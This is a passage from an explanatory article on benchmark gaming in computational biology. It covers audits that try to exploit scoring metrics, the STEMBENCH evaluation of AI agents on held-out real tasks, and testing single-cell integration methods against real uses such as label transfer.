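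Such baselines show whether an uninformed method can score well, but not whether a method can score well by exploiting the metrics. Islander had to be trained on the labels, and designing the null method that would have scored 10 points in the Virtual Cell Challenge required a close reading of the scoring code. A useful audit therefore needs someone to try to game the benchmark, and to try again whenever the metrics change. An automated search like ERA could do much of this work if organisers rewarded it for finding programs with a high average score but a low score on a held-out metric such as scGraph.

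An audit can show that a benchmark has a flaw, but not which real methods benefit from it. All the established methods scored below Islander on the fetal lung atlas, and that isn't a good reason to reject them all. An audit is more useful for deciding which metric to repair or add. A benchmark that passes may still be open to an attack that nobody has found yet.

### Testing on the real task

The most direct defence is to measure how well a method does the job users want it for, but even this can fail if the test never changes. The SPEC program that Intel's compiler sped up does a real job, converting XML documents into formats such as web pages, but its code and input were fixed and known in advance.

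STEMBENCH scores each problem by the measure that researchers in the field already use to compare methods, on data that the agents never see. One problem is to recognise autism from brain scans taken at hospitals that did not supply the training data, so a method that has only learned the quirks of particular scanners should fail. The best AI model averages 0.29 on this problem, slightly below the 0.31 of a published method. Avanesyan and colleagues have not yet checked their scores against experts' judgement. They plan to have specialists rank submissions without seeing the scores, and aim for agreement on at least 90% of pairs.

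For single-cell integration, the prediction step in the KNI score resembles a real use, because biologists often transfer cell-type labels from earlier studies to new data. Díaz-Mejía and colleagues also tested cell types outside their standard list of labels and got comparable scores, which suggests that their results don't depend on that list. Other uses need different tests, because a method can transfer broad labels perfectly and still merge the lung's two groups of endothelial cells. An analyst studying gas exchange would need to test whether those groups stay separate.
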